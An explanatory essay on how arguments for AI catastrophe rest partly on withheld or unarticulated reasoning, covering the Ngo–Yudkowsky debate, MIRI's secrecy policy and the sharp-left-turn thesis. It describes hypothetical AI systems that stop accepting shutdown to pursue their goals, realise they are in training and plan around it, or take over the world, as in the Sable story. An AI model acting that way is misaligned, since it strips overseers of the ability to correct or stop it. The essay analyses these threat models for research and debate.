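# Withheld and Unarticulated Reasoning in Arguments for AI Catastrophe

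## What does it mean for an argument about AI catastrophe to have undisclosed parts?

Some people who argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will probably cause a catastrophe keep part of their reasoning to themselves. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records a September 2021 debate about how hard such AI will be to control, between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky had no compelling explanation of what separates human minds from chimpanzee minds. Yudkowsky answered that the world would not benefit if he won the debate by correctly listing what systems like GPT-3 still lacked. Ngo asked how they might go on "while avoiding infohazards", meaning information that could cause harm if it spread.

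Readers of that exchange get a conclusion and an assurance that there are reasons for it, but one of the reasons is missing.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, regardless of what it aims at or what people use it for. Alignment means pursuing what its developers or users intend. A system that writes excellent code and uses that skill to cheat on its developers' tests is capable but poorly aligned. Both capabilities and alignment can generalize, which means they carry over to situations unlike those met in training. A model that practised on three-digit sums and can also do ten-digit ones has generalized a capability. If a model learned in English to refuse requests for poison recipes and also refuses them in Welsh, some of its alignment has generalized. Much of the argument about catastrophe concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full breadth of human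 intellectual ability, and whether its alignment would generalize as far as its capabilities.

### The public argument

Nate Soares of MIRI published the best-known case for "no" in 2022. He expects that one team's AI will eventually generalize so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need practice in each field, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection ever favoring skill at rocket engineering. Soares calls this point the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will not generalize along with its capabilities. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't, which doesn't require the AI to rewrite its own code.

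His main evidence is a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. It did so by producing hunger and a liking for sex, which led to offspring in the environment they lived in. Modern humans can reason about gene copies, which those ancestors couldn't do, but still haven't adopted fitness as a goal. They invented condoms, and they still enjoy good food for its own sake. Our ancestors' behavior did match what selection rewarded, but the match was superficial and broke down once human minds improved.

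Soares explains why reasoning would generalize when goals don't by describing good reasoning as an "attractor well", a state that many different training routes lead to. Accurate beliefs and useful habits of thought help with whatever task a system trains on, and they share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic holds for apples and pebbles. Soares calls the goal that the reasoning serves a free parameter, because the well leaves it open. Errors in reasoning cause trouble under almost any goal, but a system whose goal differs from its developers' need not run into any trouble, so no similarly strong pressure corrects the goal.

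He then imagines a company, "OpenMind", that trains its systems to let operators remove them from games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. When the system's capabilities jump, it still doesn't explain away bad news, because that part of its training improves its reasoning. But it stops accepting shutdown, because a system pursuing nearly any goal does better if it stays switched on, and a good enough reasoner will work that out.

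Soares says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", and he grants that a doubter might need to go through the counterarguments at length, including the fairly obvious one that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee these problems. He also doesn't say what would have to change inside an AI system for the jump to occur, so his argument relies on the human precedent. Ngo had questioned that precedent the year before, arguing that if culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimps, then AI systems, which learn from human culture from the start, don't have that jump ahead of them. Soares mentions the objection about culture but declines to argue it further. A believable mechanism would help his argument a good deal, but Yudkowsky had refused to supply one.

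### Information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard, or "infohazard", as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these risks partly by the form in which the information spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The AI equivalent might be the code and trained parameters of a dangerous model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when all the relevant information is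 already published. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and an expert who publicly worries about the most potent one shortens the search.

If Yudkowsky's unwritten list is a hazard at all, it would be an idea hazard. He could also make the more modest claim that it is an attention hazard. On that view, every missing ingredient may already be in a published paper, and the harm would come from a credible person pointing out which papers matter.

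Bostrom deliberately limits his definition of an information hazard to harm from true information, so a mistaken theory of how to build AGI doesn't qualify, however alarming it sounds. Anyone who calls an undisclosed argument an infohazard is therefore claiming that it is correct, and a listener who accepts the label also accepts that claim. Yudkowsky described the resulting dilemma when he and Ngo resumed their debate. He said that stating a true theory of AGI capabilities does the world a disservice, while an argument built on a false theory isn't sound. Bostrom also didn't try to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of openness, so his list alone can't settle whether a given secret is worth keeping.

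AI safety researchers have a narrower term for their version of the worry, "capability externality", which is when safety research, or an argument about safety, has the side effect of helping others build more capable AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire in this way, and they want researchers to aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

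Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether publishing an idea will do more good than harm. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrates this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It protects against rounding errors but doesn't speed anything up, so an alignment insight of that sort would be safe to publish as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI thought that its own work might turn out to resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which. This uncertainty is a weaker reason for withholding an idea than a known danger, since it means treating the idea as suspect until someone shows that it is safe.

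### Four reasons for leaving something out

The most discussed reason for leaving part of an argument undisclosed is that publishing it would, or might, be dangerous. A speaker who stays silent for this reason has a *withheld argument*, one he could state but chooses not to publish. Yudkowsky gave the clearest example in September 2021, when he claimed to have a more detailed picture than Ngo's but declined to describe it, citing the public interest.

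Sometimes a speaker leaves out reasoning because they can't put it into words. In another session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed utility, the quantity that a consistent decision-maker acts as if to maximize. Yudkowsky said that to hold the concept as he held it, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". This is an *unarticulated conviction*: its holder claims good grounds but cannot state them so that others can follow. MIRI's 2018 post offers a respectable precedent in Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena using an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put it into three lines of mathematics. An argument is *legible* when a competent outsider can follow and test each step. By that standard, Faraday's theory was not legible until Maxwell formalized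 it, but other people could already repeat his experiments. Outsiders have no such experiments to repeat when the conviction is about machines that nobody has built yet.

A third reason is that writing things up takes time. When MIRI decided in 2018 to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", one of its stated reasons was that its staff would reach important insights sooner if they focused on research and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Lack of time also seems to partly explain the gaps in Soares's 2022 post. He excerpted it from a longer piece, wasn't happy with the result, and had a colleague post it while he travelled because he thought it was better than nothing. The gaps look like the result of a busy schedule, and he doesn't attribute them to the danger of publishing.

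Reasoning can also be withheld for commercial or legal confidentiality, though the best-known example is less clear than it first appears. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and about which little else is known, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In the interview, released on November 25, 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel asked how training would need to change to fix this. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions on that, but "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He thought human learning pointed to some machine learning principle, but said that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

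Sutskever never said what the circumstances were. The critical essay *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* presumes that he wants to keep an advantage over competitors, which is probably right. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard, in which a firm risks losing ground because a rival obtains what it knows. But Sutskever's words would also fit an agreement with a former employer or a fear of misuse. He wasn't arguing that AI would cause a catastrophe at that moment, but his case is relevant because he and Yudkowsky both withheld what they thought about nearly the same subject, what current systems lack.

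Sutskever did give a public reason for thinking that the principle exists. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for either, so they may have a better general method of learning. A listener can judge that argument without knowing what the method is. Someone can therefore defend the claim that a mechanism exists while keeping the mechanism private, and an outsider can reasonably ask for at least that defense.

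### What an outsider can learn from each kind of silence

Evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A conscientious person with a theory of AGI might well refuse to publish it on grounds of danger, whether the theory is correct or they mistakenly believe it is. The refusal is about as probable in both cases, so on its own it is very weak evidence that the theory is correct. It does imply that the speaker has a theory they could state and show to a trusted reader in private. Until they do, the theory goes without outside correction. Nonlinear, an organisation that collected writing on information hazards before launching its own projects, concluded from one cautionary tale that an idea no outsider can criticise will probably be a poor one. That worry is sensible, though a single story doesn't show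 how often secrecy spoils an idea.

A trusted reader can't help an outsider assess an unarticulated conviction, because there is no document to read. The outsider has to assess the person instead, including whether the same intuition has produced correct judgements before. *Deference* means moving towards someone's conclusion because they hold it, without having checked their reasons. An outsider who gives an unarticulated conviction any weight has to rely mostly on deference.

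An argument that nobody has had time to write down could be good or bad, and a grant or a patient interviewer might get it onto paper. But if a speaker thinks that everyone's survival may depend on other people seeing the problem, a month of writing seems a small effort, and after several years a reader may fairly wonder why nobody has made it. MIRI's answer in 2018 was that plenty of others were already doing outreach and that its own people were better used on research.

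A founder who has staked a company on a trade secret probably believes in it, and that belief is some evidence that the idea is good. But hinting at a secret can also help a company attract investors, whether or not the secret is any good. The founder's belief is also about how to make AI more capable, and someone could be entirely right about that without any special insight into whether the resulting system would be aligned.

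These reasons usually occur together. MIRI adopted its 2018 policy because it worried about capabilities, wanted to save time, and thought its half-formed ideas wouldn't be much use to anyone else yet. It had also noticed that its researchers shied away from ideas whose implications they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. By MIRI's own account, the policy helped even when the fear looked "paranoid or silly upon reflection". An unpublished MIRI result from those years might therefore be dangerous, unfinished, or harmless but not written up, and outsiders could not tell which. MIRI acknowledged that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their support.

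Yudkowsky gave Ngo two different reasons for not saying more, within half an hour of one conversation. He first said that anyone who really had information about what kind of breakthrough might lead to AGI should "shut up about it" and tell only a few carefully chosen people. He then made the remark about homework exercises he didn't know how to prescribe. The two reasons are compatible, since the first concerned future breakthroughs and the second concerned utility. But a reader who treats both as cases of "infohazard" will credit him with a finished argument about utility that he had just said he couldn't put into words.

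## What did Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say, and what reasons did they give?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky declined to say why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees, or what anyone would have to add to a system like GPT-3 to get the same jump in ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to predict text and could write passable prose. Ngo had his own explanation for the human jump and wanted a rival one to compare it with.

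### Ngo's explanation and Yudkowsky's refusal

In the document that Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over, Ngo lists three differences between humans and chimps. Humans have bigger brains, three or four times bigger as he recalls. They have small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from each other. They also grow up in a rich culture. Ngo doubts that the brain's basic way of thinking changed much after the two species diverged, because their brains are so alike and evolution had so little time. In his view, chimps have a fair amount of general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to economically valuable skills.

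Ngo predicted from this that a chimp born with a human child's attention to language and cooperation, and raised in an equally rich culture, could become a productive worker, mostly in manual labor but plausibly operating machinery too. Nobody can run that experiment today, but the prediction is specific enough for a critic to say where it goes wrong.

Ngo also pointed out that Yudkowsky had once used this method himself. When the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, Yudkowsky objected by asking what produced the trend, and his answer led him to a different forecast. Ngo called such an account of the underlying mechanism "microfoundations". He thought Yudkowsky was now extrapolating from a single jump in human history without giving such an account.

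Yudkowsky rejected this in a comment beside the passage. He refused to list the missing capabilities, and said that nobody else who understood the situation would publicly describe them in a way they believed was correct. He didn't want to win with a convincing but wrong argument. He also said he never sounds confident unless he thinks his picture of the mechanism is more detailed than the other person's.

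There would be no good published explanation of AGI if everyone who understood it kept quiet, or if nobody understood it, so the lack of one doesn't favor either possibility. An outsider can check Yudkowsky's remark about when he sounds confident only by looking at whether he was right when he sounded confident on other subjects.

Ngo took Yudkowsky at his word, and four days later he apologized for "the incorrect inference" and asked how they might go on. He had concluded that Yudkowsky had no explanation because he had seen none, and he was right to drop that conclusion once Yudkowsky gave another reason for the silence. But there was still no published explanation that competed with Ngo's own. None was cut from the transcripts either, since the introduction to the series in which the two appear describes them as a complete record of the channels, with nothing of substance removed.

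By the end of his document, Ngo was more worried about AI than he had been when the debate began. He had come to think that the measures he hoped governments would take required more competent effort than he could expect from them. He wrote that ending before he read Yudkowsky's refusal.

### The dilemma

When the two resumed, Ngo asked how Yudkowsky wanted to proceed, given that he wouldn't explain his model of the difference between chimps and humans. Within twenty minutes Yudkowsky had stated the dilemma that any answer would run into. It can be written as an argument:

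1. A theory of AGI capabilities is either true or false.
2. Anyone who states a true one does the world a disservice.
3. An argument based on a false one isn't sound.
4. So nobody can state an argument that is based on a theory of AGI capabilities and is both sound and harmless.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true by definition if the argument needs the false part of the theory, but often it doesn't. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the temperatures a heat engine runs between limit its efficiency. He believed at the time that heat was a fluid, but his result survived because it didn't depend on that mistake. A partly wrong theory of AGI could support a correct warning in the same way.

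The second premise is much too broad. A true theory can be too coarse to help anyone build anything, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, had already proposed one in the margin of Ngo's document. He suggested that a mind that made fewer errors per step could gain disproportionately in programming, engineering and strategy, where success depends on long chains of reasoning. If a reasoner gets each step wrong 1% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it will complete a thousand-step chain about once in 23,000 attempts. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. This gives a reason to expect a sudden jump in what AI can do without explaining how to lower the error rate.

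The premise also equates all speech with publication. Ngo later asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable "publicly" discussing a related question, and both men knew that others would read the transcript. Telling one trusted reader in confidence would have carried different risks. Soares (2018) had listed this option as an advantage of MIRI's secrecy, since MIRI could choose which groups to share each finding with, including other safety researchers who worked in private.

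Finally, publishing a true theory does much less harm if the people who could use it already have it. Soares accepted a version of this in 2018 when he wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's results were less likely to influence capabilities. Yudkowsky had a fair reason for caution, because he couldn't see what the laboratories knew in private. But the dilemma assumes that they would have learned something new from his list, which is a factual question.

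Despite these objections, if Yudkowsky had a detailed, correct recipe that AI developers lack, he was right not to publish it. He would need a different reason to withhold a rough outline, which in practice he was willing to give.

### What he thought was safe to say

Two hours into the same session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could invent nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) by "shallow" thinking. By this they meant roughly what GPT-3 did, recombining patterns absorbed in training. Yudkowsky thought people were very unlikely to find a shallow route to nanotechnology before they built an AI that thought deeply. Ngo asked which cognitive steps the invention would require.

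Yudkowsky named several abilities an inventor would need that he hoped were "sufficiently useless to AI developers" to be safe to share. An inventor would have to discard the generalizations behind its earlier answers, and even behind its earlier questions. It would need to find new ways to represent a problem, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them, all in unfamiliar fields where nobody could feasibly simulate a billion training examples. Yudkowsky then asked why something that powerful wouldn't notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

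Most working scientists could have written that list. It describes what a discoverer does but not what would have to change inside a neural network for it to do the same, which is what Ngo had originally wanted. Still, the two of them were able to use the list to discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They agreed that AlphaFold did only a small part of a discoverer's work because it couldn't invent new abstract concepts. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", although he expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems.

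Twenty minutes after asking his question, Ngo said that thinking about nanotechnology had made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would arrive with a sharp discontinuity, and had also made him expect AGI to take longer. He later said that walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, but he wasn't sure how much of that came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic". A vivid description of a hard task can make a single deep ability seem necessary whether or not it is. Still, a harmless sketch shifted an informed skeptic's view on the disputed point without the withheld theory.

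Yudkowsky also ranked some tasks in public. He was comfortable with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends, but much less comfortable with one designing nanomachinery, which he called a different order of problem. On that ranking, an AI could prove the hypothesis while nanotechnology was still a long way off. Outsiders can use rankings like this to test some consequences of a private model.

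### Would any details have the same effect?

Yudkowsky had first tried to get around the dilemma with an argument that needed no details. He said he had often changed his mind about one thing after learning specific facts about another, and then realized that almost any specific facts would have pushed him in the same direction.

His example was the computing power that AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had estimated this by analogy with the human brain and other biological quantities. Yudkowsky said he rejected the analogy because he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by making existing networks bigger. But he thought a listener shouldn't need to hear them. He argued that nobody would estimate a computer's energy use from a person's, because we know in detail how differently the two use energy. He expected that anyone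 who knew as much about how general intelligence uses computation would also reject the biological analogy, so people should already trust it less.

This looks like a breach of a rule that Yudkowsky himself had named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is how probable the claim seems now. The right side averages how probable it will seem after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. The two sides must be equal, so a rational person can't expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average.

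Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that the brain analogy is worthless, and tomorrow she will read a study of how neural networks use computation. She thinks it 75% likely that the study will make the analogy look worse, which would move her to 36%. The other result must then move her to 12%, because 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 12 = 30. She will probably move up six points but might move down eighteen, and these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

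So under the rule, Ana can still predict which way she'll probably move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the extreme case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The rule only forbids Ana from expecting her estimate to rise or fall on average, with each possible change weighted by its probability. If she thinks she'll end up at 36% or higher whatever the study finds, her 30% is a mistake and she should raise it today.

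*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) interprets Yudkowsky's argument as advice to change the belief now. A comment on it gives a better example than Yudkowsky's. People plan projects as if nothing will go wrong, even though they would agree, if asked, that something probably will. Any particular setback would lengthen their estimate, so they should lengthen it before they know which setback it will be.

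Planners can follow that advice because they've seen other projects run late. A listener would need some comparable experience before accepting that every fact about AGI points one way. Without it, someone could use the argument to defend almost any belief. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay describes witch trials in which both an accused woman's fear and her calm counted as proof of guilt. Someone who says all the details would support their hidden theory may be right, but the listener can't tell that case from one where the speaker would have read any details as support.

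Carlsmith also works out that nobody should think there is more than a one in ten chance that their confidence in a claim will grow tenfold. A listener who gives a sharp jump in AI capabilities a 5% chance therefore can't also believe that Yudkowsky's full explanation would probably take them to 50%. If they do believe that, their 5% is too low, and otherwise he hasn't given them a reason to change it.

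Ngo answered that learning the specifics had made him less convinced. He had once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance explosively because humans had, at least by the standards of biology. After looking into how humans did it, he concluded that a sudden shift to cultural learning was part of the cause, and that AI training wouldn't repeat that shift. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have its own advantages, since people can run more of it but can't scale up human brains and join them together. Ngo had looked into that as well and had again become less convinced, because in 2021 it was hard to make a trained network better by giving it more computation while it ran. Yudkowsky said that if a design couldn't use extra computation, people were likely to invent a better one.

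Soares, who was moderating, said he heard Ngo asking Yudkowsky to either clarify his claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the abstract argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's model. He had offered it only as one way past the dilemma. He then argued more plainly that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that the story of AI looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet, so people should expect some odd thresholds in it. Ngo objected that humans would fill in for whatever AI couldn't yet do, which would smooth out its impact. Readers can weigh both arguments without knowing what Yudkowsky was keeping back.

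More of the specifics are available now. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) mentions the rise around 2024 of test-time compute, in which a model uses extra computation while working on an answer. Ngo had relied on this being difficult, and Yudkowsky had guessed that better designs would overcome the difficulty.

The brain analogy has done better than Yudkowsky expected. Cotra's central forecast of AGI in the 2050s now looks too late, and Yudkowsky had argued for an earlier date. But Alexander traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Her estimate of how much computation AGI would need still looks reasonable to Alexander, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky predicted hadn't appeared by February 2026. Yudkowsky had said that learning more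 about how AI systems use computation would make the analogy look worse, but after several years of such learning, it looked better to Alexander. This isn't a final test, because Alexander is partly judging by how far away AGI feels.

Yudkowsky also attacked the analogy without using either the secret or the abstract argument. His December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would come with it. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky then compares neurons, which typically fire at most about 200 times a second, with chips that perform a billion sequential operations a second. He concludes that a machine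 could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Readers can check each of these steps without being given a design for the machine.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

Yudkowsky's refusal was in keeping with a policy that MIRI had adopted three years earlier. Its results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares summarized the reasons in five points:

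1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.
2. Half-confused ideas wouldn't be much use to a wider audience.
3. Researchers would reach the critical insights sooner if they concentrated on research and didn't feel pressure to justify their intuitions to outsiders.
4. It was reasonable to be anxious that insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
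5. Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it helped to share an idea internally first and judge its safety only before wider release.

The first three reasons would also apply to an organization studying something harmless. The fifth and half of the fourth are about the time and attention that researchers lose by worrying. The other half of the fourth is the only part about the danger of publishing, and there Soares claims just that the worry is reasonable.

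Soares worried that MIRI's results might turn out to resemble probability theory more than interval arithmetic. If they did, he wrote, it was "much less clear" that publishing them would do good. He didn't claim that publishing would be a disaster, but he wanted to delay it, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI had been cautious in this way before the policy existed. Logical induction is its method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the method wasn't dangerous before releasing it, though it involved only moderate mathematics and no practical engineering. Soares noted that machine learning researchers weren't using it. MIRI's caution evidently covered a good deal of work that turned out to be harmless, so a reader can't infer much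 about an idea from MIRI's decision to keep it private.

The policy also covered something different from what Yudkowsky withheld in 2021. Soares outlined the new research but kept back the technical details. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, and wanted one whose results people could understand and align from the start. Soares acknowledged that the work was unfinished and that he was still confused about basic terms such as "optimization". Three years later, Yudkowsky spoke as someone with a more detailed picture of how AGI would work than Ngo had. MIRI's policy explains why such a picture would stay private, but it isn't evidence that MIRI's researchers had produced one.

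Soares didn't fully defend the policy either. He wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why", and that he wasn't giving an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same. Outsiders therefore had a summary of the reasons for secrecy, but not all of the reasoning behind them.

Soares was more forthcoming about the drawbacks of secrecy, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, would do less to speed up other people's work, and would get less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. Donors would have less to judge it by, and secrecy would bring social and logistical burdens. Soares planned to work on the recruiting problem and wasn't very worried about doing less for other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full.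 Of these, the lost feedback matters most to anyone wondering whether MIRI's private ideas were correct, since outside critics are often the ones who find a mistake. Delaying publication would also leave other people less time to build on a result, and they might spend the delay rediscovering it.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported the policy in November 2018. The only reason it gave was that open publishing could speed progress towards an unchecked superintelligent machine. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

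## How much of the case depends on what was not said?

The argument for catastrophe has five premises:

1. An AI's capabilities will generalize far beyond its training.
2. They will do so abruptly.
3. Its alignment will not generalize with them.
4. Safety methods that work on weaker systems will fail on the stronger one.
5. The result will be a catastrophe.

In 2021 Yudkowsky withheld an account of what makes one mind more capable than another. That account could support the claims about how far and how suddenly capabilities will grow, but not the claims about which goals a capable AI would end up with or whether people could stop it. MIRI's unpublished research matters even less to the case, because it was an attempt to build AI that people could align, not a proof that everyone else would fail.

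Other people have since rebuilt the argument without private knowledge. In 2022 a group of safety researchers reduced the sharp left turn to three claims: capabilities generalize far, existing alignment techniques stop working, and humans fail to intervene. Their version didn't require the change to be abrupt, though they thought abruptness would raise the risk.

### How far capabilities reach

The 2022 group also suggested how an AI could gain abilities beyond those its training gave it. It might start learning outside the training process, much as people pass on culture without any change in their genes. If it had a memory, it could write notes to itself and build on them. Or it could find a faster way to think, and do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's.

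Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, gave a fuller account in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He imagines mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite getting no new data. Byrnes explains this as a loop in which they generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on those. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could run the loop in chess because the rules determine which side has won. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can show which ideas hold up. But humans built mathematics without such a checker, by judging whether ideas made sense, and they use the same judgment in law and business. An AI that could judge ideas this way in any field could go far beyond what its makers knew.

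Byrnes also doesn't explain how anyone would build such an AI. He told a commenter that it might take a big algorithmic advance or a smaller change in training, and that he had opinions about this but they were out of scope. His argument works in either case.

In 2021 a skeptic could reasonably ask for the mechanism before believing any of this, but now there are results to look at. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. There is also some evidence that training on one set of problems helps with others. Byrnes describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers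 probably trained on problems with known answers. The models also got better at new scientific and technical problems, though he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

A machine can check answers most easily in mathematics and software, so these fields are the easy case for Byrnes's loop. METR also found models improving at tasks that are hard to score, which is closer to what he had in mind. Nobody has yet seen an AI master physics, bioengineering and psychology to the degree that Soares predicted. Still, a reader no longer needs to know Yudkowsky's secret to expect capabilities to keep spreading.

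### Whether they jump

The same results give much less support to the idea of a jump. METR's figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is very fast, but people can plot and extend that growth.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss METR's curve in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they argue that smooth growth can have sudden effects, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Over a thousand rounds, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none if each produces 0.99 new ones on average, but grow to about 21 million if each produces 1.01. They think our ancestors crossed such a threshold as their brains gradually grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that AI probably can too.

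They write "We don't know" about what took humans over the threshold. It may have been communication, abstract concepts, or several factors that all had to be good enough at once. They add that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something may "click" once those are fixed. The threshold could be one larger model away or a decade of research away.

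In 2021, Yudkowsky refused to give a list like that but implied that he could give a correct one. He may have become less sure since then, or decided that these candidates were too well known to be dangerous. He may also be keeping a better candidate to himself, as his 2021 position would require. On this page, he and Soares give ignorance as the only reason for the gap and don't mention danger. Readers of the published argument therefore only have to accept that one jump happened and that another could happen, without trusting in a hidden mechanism.

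Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal passes on its genes, but most of what it learns dies with it. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion small adjustments in the twenty years evolution takes to make one. Once people could teach their children, passing on even a ten-thousandth of that learning let culture advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't train vast numbers of short-lived learners and throw away the results, so a new AI could not make a comparable gain by starting to pass on what it learns. Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly by doing AI research, but doesn't think human evolution is evidence for this.

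Byrnes replies that Pope has explained only how ideas get passed on. Language models can already absorb ideas in bulk, but he thought that in early 2025 they couldn't weed out the bad ones and keep building on the rest to any significant degree, so a transition was still to come. He guessed it would take longer than a single training run, maybe a couple of years. Both argue from public facts about brains and training, so their arguments don't depend on knowing what Yudkowsky thinks.

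The 2022 group also suggested that an AI might improve at many skills while one weakness held them all back, and then overcome that weakness. For instance, it might come to understand that it is an AI in training and start to plan accordingly. This could produce a jump, but the group offered no evidence that any AI would develop this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a jump in the book, but in a three-chapter story about an AI named Sable that takes over the world. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists the changes made for a 40-minute video version, notes that Sable has abilities that today's most powerful models lack. One is a "parallel scaling law" that lets one mind think across hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The jump in the story comes from an invention that Yudkowsky and Soares assume. *Why did you pick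 this setup?* explains that they meant the story as an illustration, not an exact forecast, and *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that a faster plot would have felt less plausible.

### Whether alignment keeps up

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued publicly for years that alignment will fall behind capabilities. They reason that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals, and their main support for this is again evolution.

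Pope objects that each modern person learns from scratch in a world that already contains condoms, so we are a new training run rather than minds that learned in one environment and then moved to another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that natural selection can adjust only genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, while AI training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, and who will very probably come to condemn it too. They founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, so they have a stake in the answer. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to selective breeding instead.

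Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but his replacement keeps some of the worry. He imagines a designer called Ev who gives early humans sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She checks that they behave well in the Africa of the time, leaves, and returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but they have invented options she never tested. Ev might not be unhappy, since people still have children, but she would be surprised. AI developers could be surprised in the same way, although they can supervise their creations and Ev didn't. Byrnes leans pessimistic but says he isn't sure.

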